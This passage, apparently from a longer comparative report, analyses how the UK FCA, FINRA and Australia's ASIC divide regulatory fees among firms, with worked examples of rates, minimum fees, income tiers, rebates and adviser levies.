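| Advisers, arrangers and brokers (A.13) | £107.2m | 9,260 | Income, £41.4bn | £2.70 per £1,000 |
| Mortgage advisers and arrangers (A.18) | £23.8m | 4,789 | Income, £2.3bn | £11.56 per £1,000 |
| General insurance distributors (A.19) | £39.3m | 10,689 | Income, £26.4bn | £1.51 per £1,000 |
| Credit firms with full permission (CC.2) | £60.2m | 10,208 | Income, £35.3bn | £1.42 per £1,000 |
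| Listed companies and their sponsors (E) | £30.6m | 645 listed companies | Market value, £2,860bn | £63.46 down to £0.12 per £1m |

Three of these blocks use the same base, the same £100,000 threshold and a single rate, so comparing them shows how much the allocation matters. A firm with £1m of income would owe a variable fee of £10,408 as a mortgage broker, £2,427 as a financial adviser and £1,360 as an insurance broker. No band or discount within a block makes as much difference to firms of this size.

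Outsiders cannot easily check whether mortgage brokers really cost almost eight times as much to regulate per pound of income. In 2026 one trade body asked for a clearer breakdown of costs and an account of any subsidy between blocks. The FCA replied that it allocates costs according to firms' permissions and activities, and pointed to its published work programme. Narrower questions led to changes. When a trade body asked why insurance distributors were paying towards a project on simplified financial advice, the FCA agreed that they should not and removed them from the charge. It also found that it had mistakenly charged some projects to firms that use appointed representatives (agents who work under another firm's licence), and cut their block's increase from 4.4% to 0.6%.

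### Checking one rate

The published rates differ slightly from a block's allocation divided by its tariff base. For portfolio managers, dividing the £61.5m allocation by the £13,981bn tariff base gives £4.40 per £1m of funds. The published rate is £4.508, about 2.5% higher.

Two concessions in the rules probably explain this. No firm pays on its first £10m of funds, and one class of firm gets 15% off while another gets 50% off. Both concessions reduce the funds charged at the full rate, so the rate has to be higher to raise the same money. A rate of £4.508 per £1m would raise £61.5m from £13,642bn of funds, which is £339bn less than the total.

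The threshold accounts for at most about £25bn of that, since it exempts £10m for each of 2,542 firms. The discounts must account for the other £314bn or so, which they would if, for example, firms managing about £630bn took the 50% discount. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is an inference because the FCA does not publish the reconciliation.

The rate also excludes the penalty rebate. A portfolio manager that qualifies for the 28.8% reduction pays about £3.21 per £1m.

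Traders give a similar result. Dividing £70.5m by 8,242 gives £8,554, and the published charge is £8,922.80 because each firm's first trader is free.

Some of the FCA's year-on-year comparisons contain errors. It printed a 5.2% fall in advisers' income beside totals that rose from £39.4bn to £41.4bn, an increase of about 5%. For corporate finance advisers, it printed a 14.9% rise beside totals of £9.9bn and £13.3bn, which would be a 34% rise. Dividing that block's £19.4m in fees by its rate of £1.717 per £1,000 gives £11.3bn, so the £13.3bn is probably a misprint.

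### Three shapes in one rulebook

Under the same rulebook, the FCA charges large deposit-takers a higher marginal rate than small ones, all advisers the same rate, and large listed companies a much lower rate than small ones. The next table shows the bills for a small and a large firm in each group, and adds firms that trade on their own account. The bills include the minimum or base fee. For advisers and trading firms, they also include a 10.1% surcharge, which the FCA adds to the variable fees of firms whose financial soundness it supervises itself. They leave out penalty rebates and the levies that the FCA collects for other bodies.

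| Firm | Bill for 2026/27 | Bill relative to size |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with £500m of deposits | £8,985 | £18 per £1m |
| Bank with £200bn of deposits | £5.22m | £26 per £1m |
| Adviser with £200,000 of income | £2,497 | 1.25% of income |
| Adviser with £50m of income | £150,365 | 0.30% of income |
| Listed company worth £200m | £13,142 | £66 per £1m |
| Listed company worth £100bn | £111,232 | £1.11 per £1m |
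| Trading firm with 3 traders | £21,847 | £7,282 per trader |
| Trading firm with 100 traders | £974,723 | £9,747 per trader |

A bank pays nothing on its first £10m of deposits, then £16.092 per £1m up to £1.58bn, £20.115 up to £13.4bn and £26.552 above that. The top rate is 65% higher than the £16.092 rate. For the £200bn bank, the three bands come to about £25,000, £238,000 and £4.95m, so the top band accounts for about 95% of the total.

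This is the reverse of the American schedule, in which the OCC's marginal rate falls at every threshold. Mid-sized banks in the UK still pay the lowest effective rate, though, because every bank also pays a minimum fee of £1,100. Including that fee, a bank with £100m of deposits pays £25 per £1m. The effective rate falls to under £17 at £1.58bn and then climbs to £26 for the largest banks.

Advisers pay a flat £2.697 for every £1,000 of income above £100,000. The minimum fee still makes the smaller firm's effective rate about four times the larger one's.

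For a listed company the FCA charges a base fee of £6,796 plus a rate per £1m of market value, which falls from £63.46 just above £100m to £0.12 above £25bn. A company worth £100bn is 500 times as large as one worth £200m and pays 8.5 times as much. A company worth £5bn owes £94,970, and the next £95bn of value adds only £16,262, so the fee is close to capped for the largest companies.

These shapes probably reflect different kinds of work. The largest banks get the most supervision. The FCA's work on a listed company depends more on what the company publishes than on its market value, so a rise in the share price gives the FCA little extra to read. The shapes also suggest that there is no single British view of what large firms should pay. The FCA decides block by block, so in the same year a listed bank faces one rate that rises with its deposits and another that falls with its market value.

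The trader charge is proportional apart from the first trader. With the surcharge, each additional trader adds £9,823 a year to a firm's fees.

### The rise in minimum fees

The FSA linked its minimum fee to the cost of services that every firm used, such as the FSA's contact centre and the processing of regulatory returns. The FCA dropped that link in 2013. For 2014/15 it kept the standard minimum at £1,000, for the fifth year running, and expected 42% of firms to pay only the minimum. Four respondents supported the freeze and four opposed it.

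The FCA said that a minimum fee set too high makes it harder for new firms to enter, while one set too low leaves existing firms paying for the newcomers. It said it would consider raising the £1,000 minimum each year in line with inflation or its own budget, or tying it to specific costs again.

In 2022 the FCA began to raise its minimum fee in stages. It paused in 2023 to help smaller firms and resumed in 2024. The last stage raised the fee from £2,000 to £2,200 in 2026/27, and from 2027/28 it will rise in line with the FCA's running costs. The fee has grown by 120% since 2014/15, when it was £1,000, while the FCA's funding requirement, excluding consumer credit, has grown by about 61%. If the fee had grown at the same rate as the requirement, it would be about £1,600.

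The trade body put the 2014/15 bill for the adviser with £200,000 of income at £1,269, made up of the £1,000 minimum and a £269 variable fee. In 2026/27 an adviser with the same income pays a £2,200 minimum and a £297 variable fee, so the minimum accounts for almost the whole increase. Between 2025/26 and 2026/27 the smaller adviser's bill rose by 8.4%, while the bill for the adviser with £50m of income fell by 2% because the rate per £1,000 went down.

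Consumer credit firms saw the sharpest change. The FCA gives some of them a limited permission for lower-risk business, such as arranging credit for a shop's customers, and charges them half the full minimum fee. Until 2026, it also charged the smallest firms in each group less, but it has now removed those lower steps.

| Credit firm, by yearly credit income | Minimum 2025/26 | Minimum 2026/27 | Increase |
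|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permission, up to £10,000 | £800 | £1,100 | 38% |
| Limited permission, above £10,000 | £1,100 | £1,100 | none |
| Full permission, up to £50,000 | £1,500 | £2,200 | 47% |
| Full permission, £50,000 to £100,000 | £1,750 | £2,200 | 26% |
| Full permission, above £100,000 | £2,000 | £2,200 | 10% |

A shop that earns £5,000 a year from arranging credit now pays 22% of that income to the FCA, up from 16%. If credit is a sideline, the fee is a much smaller share of the shop's total income, but the shop may still decide that arranging credit is no longer worthwhile. A full-permission lender with £50m of credit income pays about 7% less than the year before, excluding the surcharge, because the rate on income above £250,000 fell from £1.539 to £1.422 per £1,000.

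The number of firms with limited permission fell by 11.4% between the two rounds, from 15,360 to 13,612. The last fee increase does not explain the fall, since the FCA counted the firms before it took effect and most other blocks shrank too. Earlier increases may have contributed.

Only one trade body objected to the final stage, asking the FCA to postpone the increase because of market conditions and cover the shortfall from its reserves. The FCA refused, saying that completing the increases "ensures our minimum fees reflect the baseline cost of regulation". It did not cost that baseline in its reply, so a small firm cannot tell whether the cost is closer to £1,600 or £2,200.

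Postponing would have cost little. The main minimum fee raises £33.2m. At £2,000 a firm it would have raised roughly £3m less, not counting the credit firms, which is 0.4% of the funding requirement. The FCA's case rests more on the principle that a firm should cover its own basic costs than on the money. The trade body argues that £200 or £700 matters more to a very small firm than a fraction of a per cent does to the rest.

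Small credit firms pay for the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, under a different arrangement. The FCA collects a general levy that covers most of the service's fixed costs, such as offices and computer systems. The levy rose from £70m to £86m in 2026/27. A credit firm with full permission and no more than £250,000 of credit income pays £35 towards the levy. Firms pay separately for casework, normally £680 a case, and from 2026/27 each firm gets an annual £2,000 discount on its case fees. Firms that attract complaints therefore pay for much of the work they cause.

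One trade body still objected that the levy was rising while complaints about credit were falling, and worried about the effect on smaller firms. The FCA replied that the ombudsman expected most of the year's complaints to concern banking and credit. The levy is easier to split this way than the cost of most FCA work, because each complaint is about one firm and can be counted.

### When the largest complain

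Larger payers have objected to helping to cover the fees of smaller ones since the FCA took over consumer credit in 2014. At the time, some respondents supported its plan to keep rates low for small firms, while others thought it unreasonable to expect large organisations to subsidise their competitors.

The sharpest recent case concerns a much smaller bill, for the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS). Professional bodies for accountants and lawyers check that their members follow the rules against money laundering. OPBAS, a team inside the FCA, checks those bodies, and they pay for it. In 2026 one of them complained that OPBAS relied on the few largest bodies for its funding and that they carried a disproportionate share.

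Each of the 22 bodies pays a minimum of £5,978, plus £39.89 for each person it supervises above 6,000. A body that supervises 6,000 people therefore pays about £1 a head. One that supervises 12,000 pays £245,318, which is 41 times as much in total and about £20 a head. One that supervises 30,000 pays £963,338, or about £32 a head.

The FCA does not say how many bodies pay the variable fee, but its figures imply that no more than seven do. The bodies supervise 90,330 people in total and, together with another small group, fund a block that costs £2.3m. After subtracting the other group's fees and the OPBAS minimums, the variable fee has to raise about £1.8m. At £39.89 a head, that means roughly 46,000 people above the threshold. Each paying body also has 6,000 people below the threshold, so the total of 90,330 allows for at most seven paying bodies. Together they provide more than nine-tenths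 of the money.

The complaint has merit if the fee should reflect cost. Each body needs a visit and a review of its procedures, and if the American bank data are any guide, the work grows more slowly than the body does. The schedule is easier to defend on ability to pay. A body with 30,000 members can spread £963,338 over all of them at about £32 each, while a body with a few hundred members would struggle to pay the £89,000 or so it would owe if all 22 bodies shared the cost equally.

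The FCA did not argue the point, because the government plans to end the arrangement. The FCA is to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of lawyers, accountants and company service providers, and OPBAS will then close. A second professional body asked for early guidance on what the new system would cost, and the FCA said it would consult in due course. After the change, the FCA will deal with the firms themselves instead of 22 bodies, so a new tariff base will probably replace the charge per supervised member, and many more payers will argue about who should pay most.

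## FINRA's charges on income, trading and staff, 2002 to 2029

FINRA charges all of its roughly 3,300 member firms on income, trading and staff, whereas the FCA sorts firms into blocks and, in most of them, divides the bill by a single measure of size. FINRA gets no taxpayer money, and these fees pay for most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets, oversees FINRA and can suspend its fee changes.

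### Three fees for three costs

In a filing that appears in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), FINRA argues that the cost of overseeing a firm depends mainly on the firm's size, how much it trades and how many registered staff it has, so it charges a fee for each.

The Gross Income Assessment rises with the yearly revenue that a firm already reports to regulators, minus any income from commodities. The Trading Activity Fee is a tiny charge on each sale of shares, options and most bonds. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, introduced it in 2002 and modelled it on the SEC's fee on sales of securities. Sales of US Treasury securities are exempt, and so are some trades that firms make on exchanges for their own account. The Personnel Assessment is a yearly charge for each registered person, meaning someone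 licensed to sell securities or to supervise those who do.

The three fees, together with a smaller charge on branch offices, brought in about 69% of FINRA's revenue in 2023. The rest came from charges for particular services, such as licensing exams and reviews of advertising.

The table applies the 2026 rates to three invented firms, each with revenue of $50m. It shows why a single measure would not adequately replace the separate charges on income, trading and staff.

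| | Investment bank | Retail broker | Execution broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered staff | 40 | 250 | 30 |
| Shares sold in the year | none | 100 million | 5 billion |
| Gross Income Assessment | $142,773 | $142,773 | $142,773 |
| Personnel Assessment | $9,300 | $56,550 | $7,050 |
| Trading Activity Fee | $0 | $19,500 | $975,000 |
| Total | $152,073 | $218,823 | $1,124,823 |
| Total as a share of revenue | 0.30% | 0.44% | 2.2% |

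If FINRA raised the same total from these three firms by charging on income alone, each would owe about $499,000. The investment bank would pay more than three times what it pays under the charges on income, trading and staff, although it has no trades for FINRA to watch.

FINRA acknowledges that its fees still match its costs only loosely. An unusual pattern of trading in one security can require more work than a much larger volume of ordinary trades, and volatile markets can raise costs regardless of volume. FINRA has no fee for examining firms, so its other charges have to cover that work.

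The three bases also change differently over time. Between 2013 and 2023 the number of member firms, which would be the base for a fee per firm, fell by about 20%, from 4,146 to 3,298. The number of registered staff hardly changed, because about three-quarters of the people at a departing firm stay registered elsewhere. Trading in shares grew by more than 70% and trading in options by more than 160%.

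### The rates, and a schedule that has moved

Like the OCC, FINRA sets its rates first, and it does so years ahead. The 2024 filing set out increases for each year from 2026 to 2029. In September 2026 FINRA postponed the remaining increases by two years (Gayed, 2026, *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4*), so the 2026 rates will now last until the end of 2028. The table uses the rates in FINRA's published schedule, with the last three columns moved to their new dates.

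| Charge | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | 2029 (was 2027) | 2030 (was 2028) | 2031 (was 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to $1m | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Income from $1m to $25m | 0.1732% | 0.1827% | 0.2056% | 0.2280% | 0.2280% |
| Income from $25m to $50m | 0.3705% | 0.3909% | 0.4397% | 0.4877% | 0.4877% |
| Income from $50m to $100m | 0.0738% | 0.0779% | 0.0876% | 0.0972% | 0.0972% |
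| Income from $100m to $5bn | 0.0520% | 0.0549% | 0.0618% | 0.0685% | 0.0685% |
| Income from $5bn to $25bn | 0.0566% | 0.0597% | 0.0672% | 0.0745% | 0.0745% |
| Income above $25bn | 0.1219% | 0.1286% | 0.1447% | 0.1604% | 0.1604% |
| Shares, per 1,000 sold | $0.166 | $0.195 | $0.232 | $0.240 | $0.249 |
| Most that one sale of shares can cost | $8.30 | $9.79 | $11.61 | $12.05 | $12.50 |
| Options, per 1,000 contracts sold | $2.79 | $3.29 | $3.90 | $4.04 | $4.20 |
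| Most bonds, per 1,000 sold (up to a cap) | $1.05 | $1.24 | $1.47 | $1.53 | $1.58 |
| Each of the first 5 registered staff | $210 | $245 | $260 | $270 | $295 |
| Each of the next 20 | $200 | $235 | $250 | $260 | $285 |
| Each one after that | $190 | $225 | $240 | $250 | $275 |

FINRA's staff charge is nearly proportional to the number of registered people at a firm. In 2026 a firm with 5 registered people pays $245 per person, and one with 10,000 pays $225 per person.

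The trading fee is proportional to the number of shares sold only up to a cap, which a sale reaches at about 50,200 shares at 2026 rates. A pension fund that sells a million shares in one trade costs its broker $9.79, while 10,000 customers who sell 100 shares each cost their brokers $195 in total. The fee does not depend on the share price, so a sale of 100 shares costs two cents whether each share is worth $10 or $500.

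### The seven income tiers

The tiers work like the OCC's bands. A firm with $100m of revenue owes $181,723: $1,200 for its first $1m, $43,848 for the next $24m, $97,725 for the next $25m and $38,950 for the last $50m. The next table shows the same calculation for other firm sizes.

| Yearly revenue | 2026 assessment | Effective rate in 2026 | Assessment at the final rates | Effective rate then |
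|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $1,200 | 0.12% | $1,200 | 0.12% |
| $25m | $45,048 | 0.18% | $55,920 | 0.22% |
| $50m | $142,773 | 0.29% | $177,845 | 0.36% |
| $100m | $181,723 | 0.18% | $226,445 | 0.23% |
| $5bn | $2,871,823 | 0.06% | $3,582,945 | 0.07% |
| $30bn | $21,241,823 | 0.07% | $26,502,945 | 0.09% |

The schedule is progressive over some revenue ranges and regressive over others. Below $1m it is regressive, because every firm pays the same $1,200. A firm earning less than about $420,000 pays a higher share of its revenue than one earning $50m. The effective rate rises from $1m to $50m, falls by four-fifths from $50m to $5bn, and then rises slightly for the very largest firms.

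The third tier causes the hump. Another $1m of revenue adds $3,909 to a firm's fee if it earns between $25m and $50m, but $549 if it earns between $100m and $5bn. Two firms with $25m of revenue each would pay 58% more in total if they merged, while two with $50m each would pay 36% less. This is an odd result for a fee that is supposed to follow size, though the differences are small relative to the firms' revenue and are probably decisive in few mergers.

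FINRA has used the seven tiers since 2008. In its 2024 account of the assessment, it lists the rates and defends keeping the structure, but does not explain why the rate is highest on income between $25m and $50m.

The high middle rate may be FINRA's way of phasing in a fixed charge. For any firm with revenue between $100m and $5bn, the assessment is exactly $126,823 plus 0.0549% of its whole revenue. A fixed charge makes sense if overseeing any sizeable firm costs a fixed amount, and the lower tiers would spare small firms from paying it all at once. This is only a guess from the arithmetic. A high middle rate can also take back a discount on the first slice of income, but that does not fit here, because a firm with $25m already pays three times the effective rate of a firm with $5bn and so has no discount to give back.

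### Firms whose income falls

Brokerage revenue rises and falls with the markets, which makes FINRA's income do the same. In 2009 FINRA changed the assessment to reduce these swings. A firm now pays the higher of the assessment on last year's revenue and the average of its assessments over the past three years.

Suppose a firm earns $100m in each of two years and $40m in the third. At 2026 rates, the assessment on $40m is $103,683, but the firm pays the three-year average of $155,710, which is 50% more. A firm's bill rises as soon as its revenue does, but comes down over three years when revenue falls. A firm with volatile revenue therefore pays more over time than a steady firm with the same average.

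FINRA said the rule had unintended effects on small firms, and in 2014 it exempted firms with revenue of $25m or less, which now pay on last year's revenue alone. A firm whose revenue falls to $5m after two years at $20m owes $8,508 instead of the $26,778 it would owe under the average.

If FINRA tests the exemption against last year's revenue, as the wording suggests, a firm's fee can jump when that revenue passes $25m. A firm with revenue of $100m in each of two years and $24.9m in the third would owe $44,865. If it made $25.1m in the third year, FINRA would charge it on its three-year average and it would owe $136,295. The extra $200,000 of revenue would add about $91,000 to its fee. Few firms will be in this position, but those that are will have just lost most of their revenue.

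### The 2024 increase

On 8 November 2024 FINRA filed a plan to raise its fees in stages, starting in 2025. Once complete, the increases would bring in about $450m a year more than the old rates. More than 90% of the new money would come in 2026 or later. FINRA said its costs were growing by 5.9% a year and that without an increase its reserves would fall below a year's spending by 2027.

FINRA chose to keep the existing split of costs among firms when it raised its fees. In a letter to its members, FINRA (2024) said that firms had asked it to do this and not to move costs in ways that favoured some at the expense of others. Every income assessment rate rises by the same proportion, about 32% between 2024 and the final year, while the $1,200 minimum stays the same.

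The other two fees rise faster, the staff charge by 40% to 45% and the charge on shares by 50%. FINRA wanted roughly equal sums from fees tied to income, trading and staff, but in 2024 the income assessment brought in more than the others because the industry's revenue hit a record. FINRA therefore planned to raise $186m more from trading, $80m more from income and $52m more from the staff assessment.

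FINRA estimated the effect by firm size, measured by number of registered staff. Micro firms have up to 10, other small firms up to 150, mid-size firms up to 500, and large firms more than 500.

| Group | Firms | Median rise in yearly fees by 2029 | Median growth per year | Average fees as a share of revenue, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1,538 | $625 | 3.4% | 0.26% and 0.31% |
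| Other small | 1,414 | $4,135 | 3.9% | 0.23% and 0.29% |
| Mid-size | 212 | $82,500 | 5.0% | 0.26% and 0.36% |
| Large | 141 | $415,000 | 5.4% | 0.18% and 0.23% |

Based on the growth rates, the median micro firm paid about $3,400 in 2024 and the median large firm about $1.4m. The last column holds each firm's revenue at its 2024 level. If the industry's revenue keeps growing as it did from 2013 to 2023, FINRA expects its fees to equal 0.31% of that revenue in 2029, compared with an average of 0.30% since 2013.

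FINRA's claim that the split of fees stays stable is true of the totals for each size group. In every year of the plan, large firms would pay 66% to 68% of the fees, mid-size firms 16% or 17%, other small firms 11% or 12%, and micro firms about 1%.

Mid-size firms have the least reason to be satisfied with the fee increase. They would bear 22% of it, more than their share of the old bill. Their average fees as a share of revenue would rise by almost two-fifths, compared with about a fifth for micro firms, making them the most heavily charged group. This could happen without anyone at FINRA intending it. If a regulator raises three fees at different speeds and freezes the minimum, the firms that gain least are those too big for the minimum to matter and too small to reach the low income rates. Some mid-size firms also trade a great deal, which adds to their trading fees.

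### Large firms pay, small firms take the examiners' time

The old split that FINRA preserved includes a deliberate subsidy from large firms to small ones. Small and micro firms are 89% of members and employ 10% of registered staff. They take up 57% of FINRA's examination time and provide 12% of its fee revenue. Large firms take up 32% of the time and provide about 67% of the revenue. Per hour of examination time, large firms pay roughly ten times as much as small and micro firms.

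That ratio overstates the subsidy, because examinations are only part of FINRA's work. FINRA also monitors trading across the markets and keeps the licensing records of more than 600,000 people, and large firms account for over 80% of them. A count of all staff time, like the hours Federal Reserve supervisors record, would give a fairer figure, but FINRA's filing did not include one.

FINRA gives several reasons for the subsidy, which together draw on all three ideas of a fair fee. Oversight is a heavier burden on small firms relative to their size, and high fees could keep new firms out, which is an argument from ability to pay. Large firms gain the most from a well-policed market because they do most of the business that depends on investor confidence. Widespread misconduct at a large firm also does more damage to that confidence, which is closer to an argument from cost or risk. FINRA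 adds that some investors prefer small firms and would lose out if fees drove those firms from the market.

The benefit argument seems to me the most useful of these for FINRA, since it would justify a charge in proportion to revenue. It does not justify the hump, because a firm with $50m of revenue presumably does not gain five times as much per dollar of revenue from investor confidence as a firm with $5bn.

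FINRA is also limited in how much it can charge any group, because some firms could offer similar services without being members, for instance as investment advisers, whom FINRA does not oversee. FINRA acknowledged that higher fees might lead some firms to leave but said it could not accurately estimate how many, partly because years pass between proposing an increase and charging it. The OCC faced the same problem with banks leaving.

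### The test of "equitable allocation"

The Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA's rules to provide for the "equitable allocation of reasonable dues, fees and other charges" among its members and others who use its systems. It also forbids rules that allow unfair discrimination between customers, issuers, brokers or dealers. FINRA therefore has to defend both how much it charges and how it divides the charges.

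To justify the size of its total fees, FINRA points to supervision by its board and the SEC, its published accounts, and its practice of returning money when it collects too much. To justify how it divides them among firms, it relies mostly on precedent. In 2009 the SEC accepted that the pricing structure "achieves a generally equitable impact across FINRA's membership", and FINRA argues that an increase that keeps the same division must be equitable too. To show how evenly the increase falls, it projected the yearly growth in each firm's fees and found a standard deviation of 2.3%, with fewer than 2.5% of firms facing an increase more than two standard deviations from the median.

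This shows that the increase treats firms alike, but not that the original split was fair. The filing does not test that by comparing fees with the full cost of each group. FINRA says its members differ too much for it to work out what each one costs, and the FCA said much the same about narrower fee-blocks. The statute requires an equitable split, not one that matches cost, so FINRA probably does not need such a study. FINRA also argues that its core fees should be considered together rather than one at a time. A firm at the top of the income hump would find that hard to rebut, because its total also depends on its staff and trading.

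The procedure also helps FINRA, because a fee change takes effect as soon as the SEC receives it. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change, and if it does, it must hold proceedings to approve or reject it. The 60 days for this filing ended on 7 January 2025, which is probably why FINRA's fee schedule describes it as approved that month.

### What firms said

There is little public record of objections to the split. FINRA told the SEC that it had neither sought nor received written comments before filing. The SEC invited letters until 18 December 2024. FINRA's page for the filing (FINRA, 2024) lists only the rule text and the notice, with no amendment or reply to comments, so any letters that arrived did not change the rule.

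Most of the bargaining had happened earlier, in FINRA's advisory committees and on its board, where ten members come from brokerage firms. Firms asked for advance notice and for increases spread over several years, and FINRA changed the plan several times in response. Firms also said they spend much more on complying with rules than on fees. Some objected to their share of the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trading database with separate fees.

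FINRA raised every firm's fees but kept its old way of dividing them, so no group got a comparison like the one that the FCA's new fee blocks gave British advisers in 2014. This may have prevented disputes, but it also means that nobody has had to defend the division in public.

Small firms have objected mainly to the amount of earlier increases. The Financial Services Institute, a trade body for independent brokerage firms, wrote to the SEC in 2012 to oppose one because of its "timing, context and size", according to BenefitsPRO's *FSI urges SEC not to let FINRA raise BD fees* (2012). Its president, Dale Brown, said the increase would add to an already heavy compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. Critics of the 2024 plan objected to more than how it split the fees. InvestmentNews' *Finra's fee increase reveals hard of hearing organization* cited a proposal in Project 2025, a policy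 programme from the conservative Heritage Foundation, to abolish FINRA and give its work to the SEC.

Larger firms have objected more directly to how costs are divided, but over a different and much smaller fee. FINRA is building a system to collect data on securities lending, in which investors lend out their shares for a charge, and expects it to cost less than $5m a year. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body for securities firms and banks, objected that the planned fees would exceed the cost of the system and that FINRA had divided the cost wrongly between the firms that submit the data and those that use it. That complaint is easier to make about one system and two groups than about three fees and seven income tiers, where a firm would first have to work out what it is subsidising.

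### Rebates, a fee holiday and a delay

FINRA's warnings about its budget soon looked too pessimistic, as trading and member revenue both grew faster than it had expected. It budgeted for operating revenue of $1,461m in 2025 (FINRA, 2025) and $1,623m in 2026 after rebates (FINRA, 2026). It has since returned money, or declined to collect it, in three ways, each of which favours different firms.

FINRA's board approved two rebates in 2025, worth $150m together (FINRA, 2026). The larger was a $100m refund of 2025 fees, which FINRA planned to pay on 31 March 2026 (FINRA, 2026). It would return the $1,200 minimum fee to each firm, then divide the rest in proportion to firms' other fees for the year, according to Investment Executive's *Brokers to get US$100-million rebate* (2026). The minimums would use only about $4m. The remaining $96m would be 7% to 10% of firms' other fees, if those totalled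 $1.0bn to $1.4bn. This formula favours the smallest firms. A firm with $1m of revenue and three registered staff would get back about two-thirds of the $1,830 it paid in income and staff fees for 2025.

The second was a holiday from the trading fee, which FINRA set at zero from October to December 2026. It had budgeted for $438.6m from the fee in 2026 and expects the holiday to cost it about $160m, according to Gayed. That is 46% more than a quarter of the amount budgeted for the year. FINRA had planned to raise the trading fee more than its other fees because that fee lagged behind the income assessment, but within two years it was bringing in too much. FINRA had warned that the cost of policing trading does not always rise and fall with trading volume.

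The holiday helps hardly any small firms. The third of firms with the highest trading fees pay about 98% of the total, the middle third 1.9% and the bottom third 0.1%. At those shares, the bottom third would save about $160,000 in total. Of the three invented firms with $50m of revenue, the execution broker would save about $244,000 if it traded evenly through the year, and the investment bank would save nothing.

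The third was the two-year delay of the remaining increases. FINRA's chair, Scott Curtis, had said at its annual conference that the board was discussing whether to shrink or delay them, according to The Wealth Advisor's *FINRA Is Weighing The Decision To Scale Back On Previously Approved Fee*. FINRA expects the delay to save the industry about $718m. The median firm saves $5,199 over four years, while an equal split among 3,300 firms would give each about $218,000, so most of the saving goes to a small number of firms.

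At the published rates, the delay saves every firm $100 per registered person over the four years. The firm with $1m of revenue and three staff therefore saves $300 on this charge and nothing on its income assessment. A firm with $50m of revenue saves about $70,000 on its income assessment, and a firm with $30bn saves about $10.5m.

None of the three measures changed the tiers or the balance between them. The final rates are the same as in the 2024 filing and will now apply from 2031.

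### Who pays the trading fee in the end

FINRA bills its members for the trading fee, but many pass it on. A firm that clears or executes trades for others commonly charges the fee to the brokerage firm that sent the order, and that firm often charges its customer. The fee then usually appears on the confirmation the customer gets after a sale.

FINRA questioned roughly 25 brokers that serve mainly individual investors and roughly 15 that serve mainly institutions. Most of the first group passed the trading fee on. FINRA does not know how common this is across its whole membership, so its projections use different assumptions about how much of the fee firms pass on. Total fees under the 2024 plan would grow by 5.3% a year. Growth falls to 4.8% without the charges that issuers and customers usually pay, to 3.9% if firms also pass on 65% of the trading fee, and to 3.1% if they pass on all of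 it.

Brokers can easily pass on the trading fee because they all pay the same rate per share. A broker that adds two cents to a sale of 100 shares is at no disadvantage, since its competitors face the same charge. The income assessment is harder to pass on because firms pay different rates. A firm with $50m of revenue pays 0.29% and a firm with $5bn pays 0.06%. If the smaller firm raised its prices to recover the difference, its customers could go to the larger one. Firms also find it hard to tie a yearly charge on income to any particular transaction. Many firms recover the staff assessment and licensing fees from their own registered staff.

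The fee with the hump is also the one firms are most likely to have to absorb, so the lack of an explanation for the hump matters more than the sums alone suggest.

Passing trading fees on to customers also weakens the claim that large firms subsidise small ones. In FINRA's 2026 budget, trading fees make up about 27% of operating revenue, and nearly all of them come from the most active third of firms. Where those firms pass the fee on, their customers pay part of what FINRA counts as the firms' contribution. That may be reasonable, since all customers benefit from an honest market, but the charge then falls on investors who sell shares and not on the profits of large brokers.

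The fee is tiny for any one customer, averaging 0.00031% of the value of the shares sold in 2023, or about three cents on a $10,000 sale. FINRA expects it to be about six cents on the same sale at the final rates. FINRA concluded that this would not noticeably change how people trade, which is hard to dispute.

FINRA refunded the $100m to member firms. If its formula counted the trading fee among the other fees, firms got back money that their customers had paid. The fee holiday is better targeted at customers, because a broker that lists the fee as a separate item has no fee to list while the rate is zero. But a broker that includes the fee in its general prices can keep the saving. FINRA expects the outcome to depend on each firm's practices and on competition, and it does not require firms to pass the saving on.

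## Disputes over Australia's adviser levy and the US Consolidated Audit Trail, 2016 to 2026

FINRA's members bargained over fees mostly in private, but objections to size-based formulas reached the government in Australia and a federal appeals court in the United States. Australia's government froze a levy that its financial regulator charges for each financial adviser. The US court struck down the formula for dividing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in American shares and options.

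### Australia's charge per adviser

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) oversees companies, financial markets and financial services. Since 2017 it has used an industry funding model to recover its costs from the firms it regulates. ASIC divides these firms into 52 subsectors, which work like the FCA's fee-blocks, and each subsector pays for its own regulation.

The basis for the levy differs between subsectors. For 2024–25, ASIC charged each listed company A$4,000 plus A$29.01 for every A$1m of market value above A$5m, up to a maximum of A$584,052 (ASIC, 2025). It charged each large private company a flat A$915.

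Firms that give retail clients personal advice pay by headcount. Each licensed firm owes A$1,500 plus a charge for every adviser, which follows from a subtraction and a division:

- charge per adviser = (the subsector's cost − A$1,500 × the number of licensed firms) ÷ the number of advisers

For 2024–25, ASIC estimated a cost of A$39.27m, to be shared among 2,680 firms with 15,233 advisers, according to Professional Planner's *Advisers see slight ASIC levy decrease* (2025). The minimum fees would raise A$4.02m. Dividing the remaining A$35.25m by the number of advisers gives A$2,314 each, the estimate that Dew (2025) reported in *ASIC confirms 2024-25 industry levy*.

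The levy is nearly proportional to the number of advisers a firm has, because the minimum fees raise only about a tenth of the money. It doesn't depend on income, so a firm pays as much for an adviser with 20 clients as for one with 200.

### Fewer advisers, higher charges

ASIC's register listed about 28,000 advisers at the start of 2019, shortly before a royal commission published its final report on misconduct in the financial industry. By July 2026 it listed 15,023, according to Professional Planner's *ASIC levy rises again as advisers hit with $600 increase* (2026). If the total cost stays the same while the number of advisers falls by 46%, the charge per adviser rises by 86%.

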